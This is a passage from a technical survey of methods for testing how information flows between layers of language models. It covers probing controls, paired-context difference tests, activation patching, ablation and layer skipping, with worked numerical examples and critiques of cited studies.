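The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

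*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same random tag in every context, so the best model for the task just memorises each word's tag.

Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. The term "control task" is now also used for untrained baselines. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, apply it to probes of text genre on a Mistral-7B with random weights.

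*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to account for position. Its probes predict which activations from step-by-step reasoning lead to the right answer after patching. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. With the within-position shuffle, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. The control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, which may have lowered their scores and raised selectivity a little.

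For a regression between layers, the equivalent target is a random vector for each token type. If the source contains only the token's 768-dimensional embedding and the text consists of 5,000 equally frequent token types, least squares reaches an R² of about 768/5,000, or 0.15. Holding out documents does not lower the score, because the same tokens recur in new text. In ordinary text, a few common tokens account for much of the variance, so a linear map could score considerably higher just by fitting those tokens.

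## Changing the context while keeping the token

Two layers can predict each other well just because both encode the current token and its position, even if they share no information from the rest of the text. To isolate the effect of context, an experimenter can run the model on the same token at the same position after two different texts, then subtract one activation from the other. This removes what the token and position contribute on their own.

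### Splitting an activation into four parts

Take an activation $h$ at position $t$, and let $s$ be the token that stands there. The activation splits into

$$h = \mu + a_s + p_t + r.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the average activation over the data set. The token part $a_s$ is the average deviation from $\mu$ for token $s$, the position part $p_t$ is the same for position $t$, and the context remainder $r$ is what is left. Some tokens occur more often at certain positions (a capitalised "The" often opens a text), so it is better to estimate the token and position parts together, in one regression with an indicator for every token and every position.

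In the first section's example, "bank" ended in the state (1, 2) after "river" and (0, 3) after "savings". The average of these two states is (0.5, 2.5), and subtracting it leaves remainders of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* uses a related split, but takes the average for each text instead of each token. The text average mostly captures topic. The particular effect of "river" on "bank" is left in a residual, together with token identity.

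The same paper compares the size of the position part with that of the whole activation after centring. The ratio, averaged over layers, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the text. It uses only the strongest direction in each, so it isn't a share of the variance. A comparison of two GPT-2 layers could therefore score high largely because both encode position. This is less of a concern in Llama 2, probably because it brings position in only through attention, while GPT-2 adds a learned position code to its embeddings.

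Rare tokens make the token part look too large. With $n$ occurrences of a token, its average absorbs $1/n$ of the context variance, so a token that occurs once has no remainder. If the token accounts for 70 per cent of the variance and the context for 30, the estimate for the token would be 85 per cent with two occurrences per token and 73 per cent with ten.

### A high score that ignores the context

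Suppose the position is fixed, the token part accounts for 70 per cent of the target's variance, and the context remainder accounts for the other 30. A map that reproduces the token part exactly and ignores the context has an R² of 0.7, but it predicts no change when the same token appears in a different context.

Write $\Delta y_i$ for the change in the target between the two contexts of pair $i$, and $\Delta\hat y_i$ for the predicted change. The score on differences is

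$$R^2_\Delta = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\Delta y_i - \Delta \hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\Delta y_i\|^2}.$$

A map that always predicts no change scores 0. The ordinary score and the score on differences can be far apart:

| What the map predicts | R² on activations | R² on differences |
|---|---|---|
| All of the token part, none of the context remainder | 0.70 | 0 |
| All of the token part, half of the remainder's variance | 0.85 | 0.5 |
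| None of the token part, all of the remainder | 0.30 | 1 |

If the source is the embedding, the score on differences is exactly 0, because the token starts from the same vector in both contexts.

When the two contexts are independent, half the mean squared difference also gives a direct estimate of the context variance. Each context contributes its own remainder, so the differences in the example have a variance of 0.6, twice the context variance of 0.3 in the activations. This estimate doesn't use token averages, so it avoids the problem with rare tokens.

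### Ways to change the context

Each of the following changes leaves the current token as it was.

| Change | What remains of the context | What a change in the activation can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The last $k$ tokens | Earlier text, or the shorter length |
| Shuffled tokens | The words | Their order |
| Shuffled sentences | The sentences | The order of the sentences |
| Reversed sentences | The sentences, and which ones are adjacent | Their direction and their distance from the token |
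| Another document's text | Only the length | Topic, wording, style and order |
| One replaced word | Every other token | That word |

Truncation is the hardest to interpret because it also moves the token to an earlier position and puts a different token at the start of the text, where activations can be abnormally large. Context length can also have an effect of its own. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) ran two language models on random tokens and found that perplexity still fell with context length, along a curve about as steep as the one for natural text. Replacing distant text with other text of the same length is therefore a safer test of its influence than deleting it.

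The other changes also need care near the current token. If the token is the second half of a word, shuffling can separate it from the first half and make it part of a different word. Keeping the last few tokens in place prevents this, but then the test no longer measures their influence.

### The paired-difference test

The test compares the changes in two layers:

1. Choose tokens from many documents. For each one, build a second context of the same length, so that the token keeps its position.
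2. Run the model on both versions and record the source and target activations at that token.
3. Fit a map on some of the documents and keep the others for testing.
4. For each test pair, subtract the second activation from the first in both layers, which gives $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$. The map's intercept cancels, so the predicted change is $\Delta x W$.
5. Compute $R^2_\Delta$, and compare it with the score after refitting on source and target differences matched at random between documents.
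6. Report this score alongside the ordinary R² for each context and the size of the changes relative to the target's variance.

The last item matters most for single-word replacements. If the target hardly changes, rounding errors could make up much of the difference, so a low score would be weak evidence about the layers.

In step 3, the experimenter can fit the map on either activations or differences, and the results can disagree. Suppose the source has one dimension, which holds a token value with variance 0.7 plus an independent context value with variance 0.3. The target holds the token value minus the context value. A regression on activations gives a weight of 0.4 and an R² of 0.16. The same map has an R² of −0.96 on differences, because it gets the direction of every change wrong. A regression on differences gives a weight of −1 and an R² of 1. Fitting on activations and scoring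 on differences tests whether the original map picked up the context, while fitting on differences tests whether the layers' context remainders have any linear relation.

A constant shift can inflate the score. Scrambling the text might shift every activation in the same direction, whatever the original text was. If that shift makes up 80 per cent of the squared differences, a map that predicts only the shift scores 0.8 without distinguishing one text from another. Subtracting the average difference, separately for each kind of change, reduces that map's score to 0.

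The test does not remove the effect of copying by the residual stream either. Suppose the source's context remainder has a variance of 0.2, and the layer adds unrelated context information with a variance of 0.1. The identity map then scores 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, on differences, although the source does not predict any of what the layer added. For adjacent layers, the change in the layer update is again the better target.

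### Holding the final token fixed

No published study seems to have run this test between the layers of a language model. The closest design is in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026). Haim and McNamee took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 15 tokens and 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens, each ending in a full stop. They also made versions with the words shuffled but the full stop still at the end, and ran everything through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

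None of these models adds a position code to the embedding, so all the full stops start from the same vector. Any variation among them in later layers comes from the context or, in the longer passages, from small differences in position. Haim and McNamee scaled every activation to the same length, then measured the effective number of directions in which the activations varied. For the full stops, this number rose and fell in the early layers and then levelled off. It tended to be higher for ordered text than for shuffled text. For tokens a few places earlier, which differed from passage to passage, the curve of this number across layers was broader and often had several peaks.

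The curves suggest that the order of the context affects the full stop's activation. They don't show whether the context remainder in one layer predicts the remainder in another, since Haim and McNamee analysed the layers separately. The full stop may also be an unusual token, because it closes the sentence the model has just processed. The curves had a different shape in untrained models, but that comparison used only short, ordered passages.

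In a second example, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of first-person statements typical of one of three personas: a psychopath, someone interested in science, and an agreeable person. Every prompt ended with the line "Another statement about myself:", so the final token was always the same. They subtracted from each activation the average over the three personas for prompts with the same number of statements, which removes most of the effect of prompt length. They then expressed each activation as a weighted combination of three vectors, one per persona, obtained from other statements.

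After the sixth layer, the weight on the psychopath vector rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.60 with 16 and 0.95 with 128. The share of variance that the three vectors explained rose from 0 to 0.72. When a prompt mixed statements from two personas, the weight followed the proportions of the mixture, with a correlation of 0.985. The context therefore moves the activation of an unchanged token in a graded and consistent way. The sixth layer separated the personas most clearly, which makes the result look slightly stronger, but the twelfth layer gave nearly the same final weight. Each persona had only three test sequences.

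### The current token's share across layers

Yan and colleagues also measured how the contributions of token and context change with depth in a small six-layer transformer whose training data they controlled. Each training sequence came from one of three Markov chains over six symbols. In each chain, the current symbol determined the probabilities for the next one, and these probabilities differed between chains. The model could identify the chain only from the preceding symbols.

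They regressed each layer's activations on three groups of predictors: the current token, the chain, and the model's output logits, which are its raw scores for the possible next tokens. The data came from 8,192 sequences at positions 170 to 189, after subtracting the average activation at each position. For each group they report a partial R²,

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{all}} - R^2_{\text{without}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{without}}},$$

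which is the share of the variance unexplained by the other two groups that this group explains.

| Layer | Current token | Chain | Output logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.89–0.94 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Third | 0.89–0.94 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.36 |
| Sixth | about 0.73 | about 0.42 | 0.86 |

The token's contribution falls, but the contribution of the context does not simply rise in its place. The chain's own contribution peaks in the third and fourth layers and then declines, while the signal for the next token keeps growing. That signal depends on both the current token and the chain, so information about the context has not disappeared from the top layer. It has merged with information about the token. (The model computes the logits from the top layer's state, so a close relation there is partly guaranteed.)

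The token's contribution probably falls more steeply than the table suggests. All three groups together had an R² of 0.92 to 0.97 in every layer. With a joint R² of 0.95, a partial R² of 0.92 means that the token alone explains 58 per cent of the total variance, but a partial R² of 0.73 means it explains only about 14 per cent.

Variation between tokens can hide the context. Yan and colleagues tried to recover the chains from the fourth layer without labels, using principal component analysis followed by clustering. In a model trained on many additional chains, the recovered directions identified the most likely chain at 51 per cent of positions. When they first conditioned on the current token, the figure rose to 99 per cent.

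A label such as the chain works only if it summarises what the model keeps from the context. In another experiment, the researchers hid strings of balanced brackets among random symbols. Together, the whole string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance at positions where the model had to match a distant bracket. The paired-difference test has an advantage here because the experimenter doesn't have to name the relevant feature of the context.

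### Replacing one word

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, made much smaller changes. They used a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and replaced one token with the token whose embedding was most similar. For each of 500 reviews, they selected the five replacements that changed the embeddings least, and measured the distance between the model's representations of the original and altered text at every layer. The average distance grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to classification.

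The growth is consistent with a small change spreading from one token to others through attention. It could also come from activations getting larger with depth, because the study did not divide distances by activation size. The comparison seems to include the replaced token, so it does not isolate the effect on unchanged tokens. In BERT, unlike in a decoder, the replacement can also affect earlier positions.

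The choice of replacements also limits the result. The tokens with the smallest effects were mostly punctuation marks and numbers, and replacing a comma in a review gives little evidence of how a meaningful word would affect the tokens around it. In a separate comparison, replacing rare tokens changed the embeddings more than replacing common ones, possibly because rare tokens have fewer close substitutes. A test between layers should therefore use replacements that change the embeddings by similar amounts, or report scores separately by the size of the change.

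### How far back the context matters

The right change depends on how far back the relevant context lies. Barenholtz measured how much the order of earlier text helps Llama-3.1-8B predict a fixed stretch of 30 tokens. The context grew in steps from 0 to 1,024 tokens, either intact or with all its tokens shuffled. At each step, Barenholtz divided the fall in perplexity with the intact context by the number of tokens added, then subtracted the same quantity for the shuffled context. The result, $P(d)$, is the extra benefit per token from ordered text at distance $d$.

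Across ten collections of written and spoken language, $P(d)$ fell roughly as $1/d$, with an average exponent of 1.04. Under an exact $1/d$ law, the tokens 10 to 100 places back contribute as much in total as those 100 to 1,000 places back. Truncating the context to 100 tokens would then remove half of the influence of tokens 10 to 1,000 places back, even though each distant token contributes little. When influence was measured by log-probability instead of perplexity, the average exponent was 1.18, and the same calculation gives about 40 per cent.

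Barenholtz also compared ways of disturbing the text. The effect of reversing or shuffling whole sentences approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. The additional effect of shuffling the words inside the sentences declined much more slowly, with a slope of −0.78 on logarithmic axes, compared with −1.26 for the order of sentences. A test that only reorders sentences could therefore miss most of the long-range influence.

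Another version of the experiment shuffled only the tokens in one band of distances and kept the nearer text in place. The effect of this shuffling fell faster than $P(d)$, with a slope of about −1.3. The same design could show at what distances the context changes two layers together. Barenholtz measured only predictions, so the results don't show which layers carry the distant information or whether they share it.

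### Controls for predicting brain recordings

Researchers who use language models to predict brain activity face a similar problem. A model's features may predict a brain recording because both vary with the timing of words or the sound of speech, even if the model and the brain represent context in unrelated ways.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) used ridge regression to predict neural recordings from people listening to stories or watching films, with features from eight language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Some controls altered the context by reversing it, resetting it at each sentence, shuffling tokens, or shuffling blocks within a story. Others used features shifted in time, or random features with the same number of dimensions or the same correlation between neighbouring time points.

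Predictions beat the baseline in many of the 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and score, but only 67 combinations also passed the comparison with these controls. Jia compared the real features with the highest-scoring control, which is a strict standard because the best of several noisy controls will sometimes win by luck. The 432 combinations are also not independent tests, because they overlap in their models and recordings.

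The study illustrates why one control is not enough, because features can beat random numbers but do no better than features computed from a scrambled context. Its numbers don't directly measure how well one transformer layer predicts another. A brain recording, for instance, has no residual stream that copies the model's activations.

### When the altered text is unlike the training data

Scrambled text is unlike almost anything in a language model's training data. If a map fitted on ordinary text fails on scrambled text, that may be because the activations are outside the range where the map works. Conti and colleagues raise this concern about altered inputs in general, and they chose similar tokens as replacements to avoid it.

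A linear map fitted on natural text can fail badly on scrambled text even if the source completely determines the target. Suppose a layer computes $y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, the absolute value of $x$. On natural text, $x$ is 1 or 3, and the map $\hat y = x$ is perfect. On scrambled text, $x$ is −1 or −3. The target is still 1 or 3, but the map predicts −1 or −3, and its R² is −19. Refitting on the scrambled text gives $\hat y = -x$ and an R² of 1.

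It is therefore useful to report scores on held-out documents for both the original map and a map refitted on altered text. If only the refitted map scores well, the layers are still linearly related, but by a different linear map. If both score poorly, distribution shift alone does not explain the original map's low score. A high score after refitting is evidence only about the kind of text used for refitting, and does not show that the model processes scrambled text in the normal way.

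Natural contexts avoid most of the problem. To compare two occurrences of "bank" at position 200, an experimenter can find the word in two documents and start each text 199 tokens before it. Both texts are then ordinary prose, with no join between one document's context and another's sentence. But topic, style, grammar and the preceding word all change together, so the experimenter cannot tell which of them matters.

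Replacing a word with a similar one gives more control, but the words with the most similar embeddings are not always synonyms. In an example from Conti and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" are "embarrassed" and then "proud". Substituting "proud" would produce a natural sentence with a different meaning. Replacements therefore need to be checked for meaning as well as grammar, for example by human readers.

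*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* found that the position part of BLOOM, another language model, occupied about ten directions on both random tokens and ordinary text. This suggests that removing the position part is still reasonable for altered text. But the directions can change even if their number doesn't, so it is better to estimate the position part separately for each kind of text.

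### Separate routes to the same context

The source and target layers can each get information about the context independently from another position, so even a perfect score on differences does not show that this information reached the target through the source.

Suppose the first token holds a value $c$, which is 1 or −1 depending on the text, and the second token is always the same. In the first layer, attention copies $c$ from the first token into dimension 1 of the second token's state. In the second layer, another attention head also copies $c$ from the first token, this time into dimension 2. The source state at the second token is $(c, 0)$, and the next layer update is $(0, c)$.

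Changing $c$ from −1 to 1 changes the source by (2, 0) and the update by (0, 2). A linear map predicts this change exactly, so $R^2_\Delta$ is 1. The target is the update, so copying by the residual stream cannot explain the score. Yet the second layer never used dimension 1, so setting that dimension to zero would leave the update unchanged.

A Granger-style test that adds the first token's state to the regression would not distinguish the two routes, because the recorded values would be the same if the second layer had taken $c$ from dimension 1. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to change the source activation while leaving the other positions unchanged, for example by patching in the activation from the other context.

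## Checking predictions by intervening on activations

A regression on recorded activations cannot show whether a layer uses the activations that predict its own. Testing this requires intervening on the source activation.

### Prediction without effect, and effect without prediction

Suppose an activation $z$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The source holds $x = z + e$, where $e$ is independent noise that is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The target holds $y = 2z$, which a later layer computes from $z$ without using $x$. The variance of $x$ is 1.25 and its covariance with $y$ is 2, so the regression weight is 1.6 and R² is 0.8. If the experimenter changes $x$ from −1.5 to 1.5, the regression predicts that the target will rise by 4.8, but the target doesn't change.

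The same thing happens between separate models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Prediction worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. Nothing in the small model can affect the large one, so the match must come from what they share, including the text they both process.

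Csordás and colleagues infer that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because any new computation could be in the part that the maps fail to predict. Csordás and colleagues also divide the error by the norm of the whole state, so a large component shared by all tokens makes the error look small.

Conversely, a source can have an effect that a linear map misses. Let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a later layer compute $y = x^2$. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is 0, so R² is 0. But changing $x$ from 0 to 1 changes $y$ from 0 to 1. An intervention can also miss the dependence if both values of $x$ give the same $y$, as when $x$ changes from −1 to 1.

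### What ablation and patching hold fixed

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the text, usually zeros or the average over a data set. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's activation from a run on another text. In both methods, the model uses the new value to recompute every activation that the replaced one can affect, while the input and all other activations stay the same, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) specifies.

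The methods differ in how much information they change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". An activation in this run may encode the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Setting the activation to zero removes all three, while patching in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

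| Intervention | Replacement | What stays the same in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | Average over a data set | The part common to all texts |
| Activation patching | Activation from another text | Whatever the two texts have in common |
| Path patching | As in activation patching, but for one later component only | As in activation patching; all other components receive the original |

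Zero ablation can greatly exaggerate a component's importance. If a component's output is 10.1 for half the texts and 9.9 for the other half, zeroing it changes the output by about 10, although the output varies by only 0.2 between texts. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 10, which changes it by 0.1.

Patching identifies the source of the information in the example at the end of the previous section, in which two layers separately copied a value $c$ from the first token. Patching the second token's state from the other text changes that state from $(c, 0)$ to $(-c, 0)$, but the next layer's update is still $(0, c)$. Patching the first token's state changes the update to $(0, -c)$, so the information came from the first token. The test should measure the update because the residual connection carries any change in the source into the next full state.

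The result also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Patching a corrupted A into a normal run breaks C, but patching a normal A into a corrupted run does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, the corrupted A does not break C in the normal run, but the normal A restores it in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching into the normal run as a test of whether an activation is necessary, and patching into the corrupted run as a test of whether it is sufficient.

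Ablation and patching can also disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that every single patch can flip a decision when no single ablation does. For example, suppose two components each contribute −½ to a score, and the decision depends on whether the score is positive. Removing one component leaves −½, so the decision doesn't change. Patching in that component's activation from another text, where it contributes 1, raises the score to ½ and flips the decision.

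### Inserting a predicted activation

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, combined ridge regression with an intervention in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Their maps predict the state $k$ layers later at the same token position:

$$\hat h_t^{\ell+k} = T_r h_t^{\ell} + b.$$

They collected activations for 250,000 tokens, used 60 per cent of them to fit the map, and chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation. They then used a singular value decomposition to limit the map to rank $r$, so it can pass on only $r$ independent directions.

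They scored the maps on features from sparse autoencoders instead of on raw dimensions. Each feature at the target layer has a direction $d_f$, and R² compares $d_f^\top h_t^{\ell+k}$ with $d_f^\top \hat h_t^{\ell+k}$ on test tokens where the feature is active. They selected about 5 per cent of the 16,384 features per layer, favouring those with a coherent meaning and a strong causal effect. They interpreted a high R² as a sign that the stream transported the feature linearly, and a low R² as a sign that the layers in between computed it.

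Many features in the tenth layer had an R² above 0.95 when predicted from one or four layers below. That number fell as the distance grew. Features in later layers were harder to predict even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without deleting old ones, while later layers have to overwrite them. They predict the full state and do not compare their maps with the identity map, so copying alone may explain much of the high R² over short distances.

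For layer 21, however, average R² was lowest with a source ten layers below and rose again for sources further away. On a workshop poster, Szablewski and Masiak report the same reversal for deeper layers in general but do not explain it. Perhaps the earliest states hold the identity of the current token in a form that is easier for a linear map to use. The rise could also come from the scoring, which leaves out features with an R² of −1 or less. If two features score 0.4 and −0.9, their average is −0.25, but if the worse one falls to −1.1, it is excluded and the average rises to 0.4. Using the same features at every distance would rule this out.

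They also compared each map with the best possible linear map of the same rank. After whitening the target, the highest possible R² at rank $r$ is

$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}}(r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i^2,$$

where the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations between the two layers. For neighbouring layers, the share of this ceiling that the map reached grew almost linearly with rank. Over seven or ten layers it levelled off early. Szablewski and Masiak estimate the number of directions involved as $(\sum_i \rho_i^2)^2 / \sum_i \rho_i^4$, which gave 2,198 for neighbouring layers, 1,453 over seven layers and 1,291 over ten.

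These numbers measure how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If every canonical correlation were 0.1, the estimate would still be the full 2,304. Two unrelated layers would give an estimate of about 1,152, half the full value, when tokens far outnumber dimensions. The 1,291 is therefore weak evidence of a large channel unless the correlations are also high.

The researchers removed the source activation, inserted the predicted vector at the target layer, and measured perplexity on 100 sequences of 256 tokens. As a worst case, they set the target state to zero. With five positions changed per sequence, the predicted vectors caused less than 1.2 per cent of the worst-case damage when the source and target were fewer than five layers apart, and 7.1 per cent when they were ten layers apart. With all positions changed, the figure was at most 13.5 per cent.

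Szablewski and Masiak call the increase marginal, but the percentages seem to refer to the logarithm of perplexity. Their worst-case value, 12.4529, is the natural logarithm of Gemma 2's vocabulary size (256,000), which is the log-perplexity of a model that guesses uniformly. If the intact model had a perplexity of 12, closing 13.5 per cent of the gap to uniform guessing would raise it to about 46.

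The test shows that a predicted vector can replace the real one reasonably well over short distances. A high R² alone does not guarantee this, as replacing feed-forward blocks with linear maps showed. But the test does not establish that the target got its information from the source. In the example with $y = 2z$, $1.6x$ would also be a fair substitute for $y$, even though $x$ has no effect on $y$.

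The study covers one model. It maps only between states at the same position, so it leaves out information that attention brings from other tokens. Szablewski and Masiak also note that their maps cannot distinguish a feature that the residual stream carried up from one that is a linear combination of earlier features.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Csordás and colleagues used interventions to find out which layers build on one another in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran a text normally, ran it again with layer $s$ skipped, and compared each later layer's update in the two runs. With $u^{\ell}$ for the normal update and $\bar u^{\ell}$ for the update after skipping, the measure is

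$$\frac{\|u^{\ell} - \bar u^{\ell}\|}{\|u^{\ell}\|}.$$

For example, if an update changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Copying does not affect the score, because removing layer $s$'s update from the stream matters only if it changes a later layer's update.

The main results are maximum effects over all tokens in ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's output just as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

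Around the middle of the model, updates also become smaller relative to the residual stream, so later layers have less to respond to. This probably contributes to the result, but these small updates still matter for the output.

In a variant, they skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. So most layers in the second half seem to compute little that later tokens use.

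Taking the maximum makes the weak effects more convincing, since no token in the ten problems showed a larger effect, but it makes the strong effects less informative, because each could come from a single token. Ten mathematics problems are also a narrow sample.

A regression could easily give a different impression of the late layers. In Salfati's experiments on Mistral 7B, for instance, the R² for predicting a layer's update from its input was highest in the last layer. Both findings can be true of the same model, because a late layer's update can depend predictably on what early layers added to the residual stream but not on what the layers just before it added.

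To find direct connections, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from a later layer's input without letting the change spread through the layers in between. A few pairs of layers, not always close together, had unusually strong direct connections. On later tokens, such pairs can reveal mechanisms like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

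An earlier study, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy on the most likely next token. That range evidently excludes the first layer, where deleting or swapping was catastrophic in every model.

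In the middle layers, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. After a swap, the upper layer runs first, without the lower layer's update. If one layer adds 1 to a number and the next adds 2, the order doesn't affect the result, but deleting either layer does. If the second layer doubles the number instead, a starting value of 3 becomes 8 in the normal order and 7 after the swap. Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swaps as a sign that some layers' operations can run in either order.

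However, they measured the effect on the output, and a stable output does not prove that two layers are independent. Later layers may have corrected the error, or other layers may do the same work. Csordás and colleagues' measure is more direct because it records how the later layers respond.

### Patching the meaning of an ambiguous word

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) patched activations between contexts that give the same word different meanings, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The word is a single token at the same position in both sentences, as in the context changes of the previous section.

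At each layer, they moved the word's activation from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its run. They counted how many of the ten most likely tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the activation. The table gives this overlap for homonyms (words with several unrelated meanings), as a range where the two patching directions gave different results. It also gives the mean (for GPT-2) or median (for the other models) cosine distance between the word's activations in two contexts, measured on a larger set of sentences.

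| Model | Layers | Cosine distance | Token overlap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Early | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| | Middle | 0.22 | 0.77–0.79 |
| | Late | 0.17 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Early | 0.48 | 0.28–0.34 |
| | Middle | 0.55 | 0.73–0.78 |
| | Late | 0.48 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Early | 0.38 | 0.23–0.24 |
| | Middle | 0.63 | 0.66–0.69 |
| | Late | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The patching results show that a late activation almost completely determines the prediction, although based on the distances alone, the late layers seem to lose part of the distinction between the two meanings. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction survives in a form that cosine distance does not capture well. The pattern was similar for words whose meanings are related, such as "mouse".

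However, the late overlap may largely result from the test's design. The paper does not state the position at which predictions are read. If it is the position of the patched word, replacing the state after the top layer necessarily replaces the whole prediction. The high values suggest that it is, since a top-layer state cannot affect the prediction at any other position.

The early values are also less informative than they look. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before patching, so an overlap of 0.23 to 0.34 may mean that early patches had almost no effect.

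The middle layers are therefore the most interesting, because the remaining layers can still attend to the original sentence, yet the patched activation already determines about two thirds to four fifths of the top ten tokens. This is evidence that the word's own state carries much of the relevant context by then. That context may include more than the word's meaning, since the patch also transfers grammar and anything else that differs between the sentences.

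Zeroing single layers gave less consistent results. In Llama, it reduced the cosine distances in later layers by only about 4 to 14 per cent but removed 95 to 100 per cent of the difference between the predictions. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer severely disrupted both the distances and the predictions, but zeroing a late layer had much less effect.

### Unnatural activations

An intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying only the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. They extend the proof to nearly all shapes of natural activations. In experiments with three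 common intervention methods, the altered activations also differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless because moving the activation in that direction doesn't affect later layers. Others can switch on computations that the model never normally uses. In the circle example, suppose the next layer computes $\max(0, a + b - 1.5)$ from the coordinates $a$ and $b$. The result is always 0 inside the circle, where $a + b$ is at most about 1.41. At (1, 1) it is 0.5, so the experimenter would measure an effect that no real text could cause.

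Patching a token's whole state reduces the problem because the inserted vector comes from a real run, although its combination with the surrounding tokens may still be unnatural. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that patching between similar prompts tends to disturb a model less than ablation does. Grant and colleagues added a training loss that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. They present it as a first step toward a solution.

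Experimenters can also check for unnatural activations after the fact. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of normal ones, relative to their covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

By default it flags activations with $D > 2$, and treats a flagged activation as a potential problem if patching it has at least a tenth of the original effect. If the formula applies to all dimensions as printed, this threshold is far too low, because a typical Gaussian activation with 768 dimensions has a $D$ of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. A better threshold would be based on normal activations that weren't used to estimate the mean and covariance.

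### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on this "Hydra effect" in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 0.6. They argue that an ablation's effect usually remains visible because the compensation is incomplete. That holds for strong components, but a weak component's remaining effect could be too small to distinguish from noise.

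Path patching can separate the head's direct effect from the compensation. If the experimenter removes the head's output only from the input to the final prediction, the backup components still receive that output and do not change. The score then falls by the full 2, which is the head's direct effect in the original run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of losing the head, which is a fall of only 0.6 because the backup components contribute 1.4.

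### When to screen before intervening

Using predictions to choose which whole layers to test saves little work, so it makes more sense to test them all. Skipping each of 32 layers in turn takes 32 extra runs per text, and the results are easier to interpret than regression scores.

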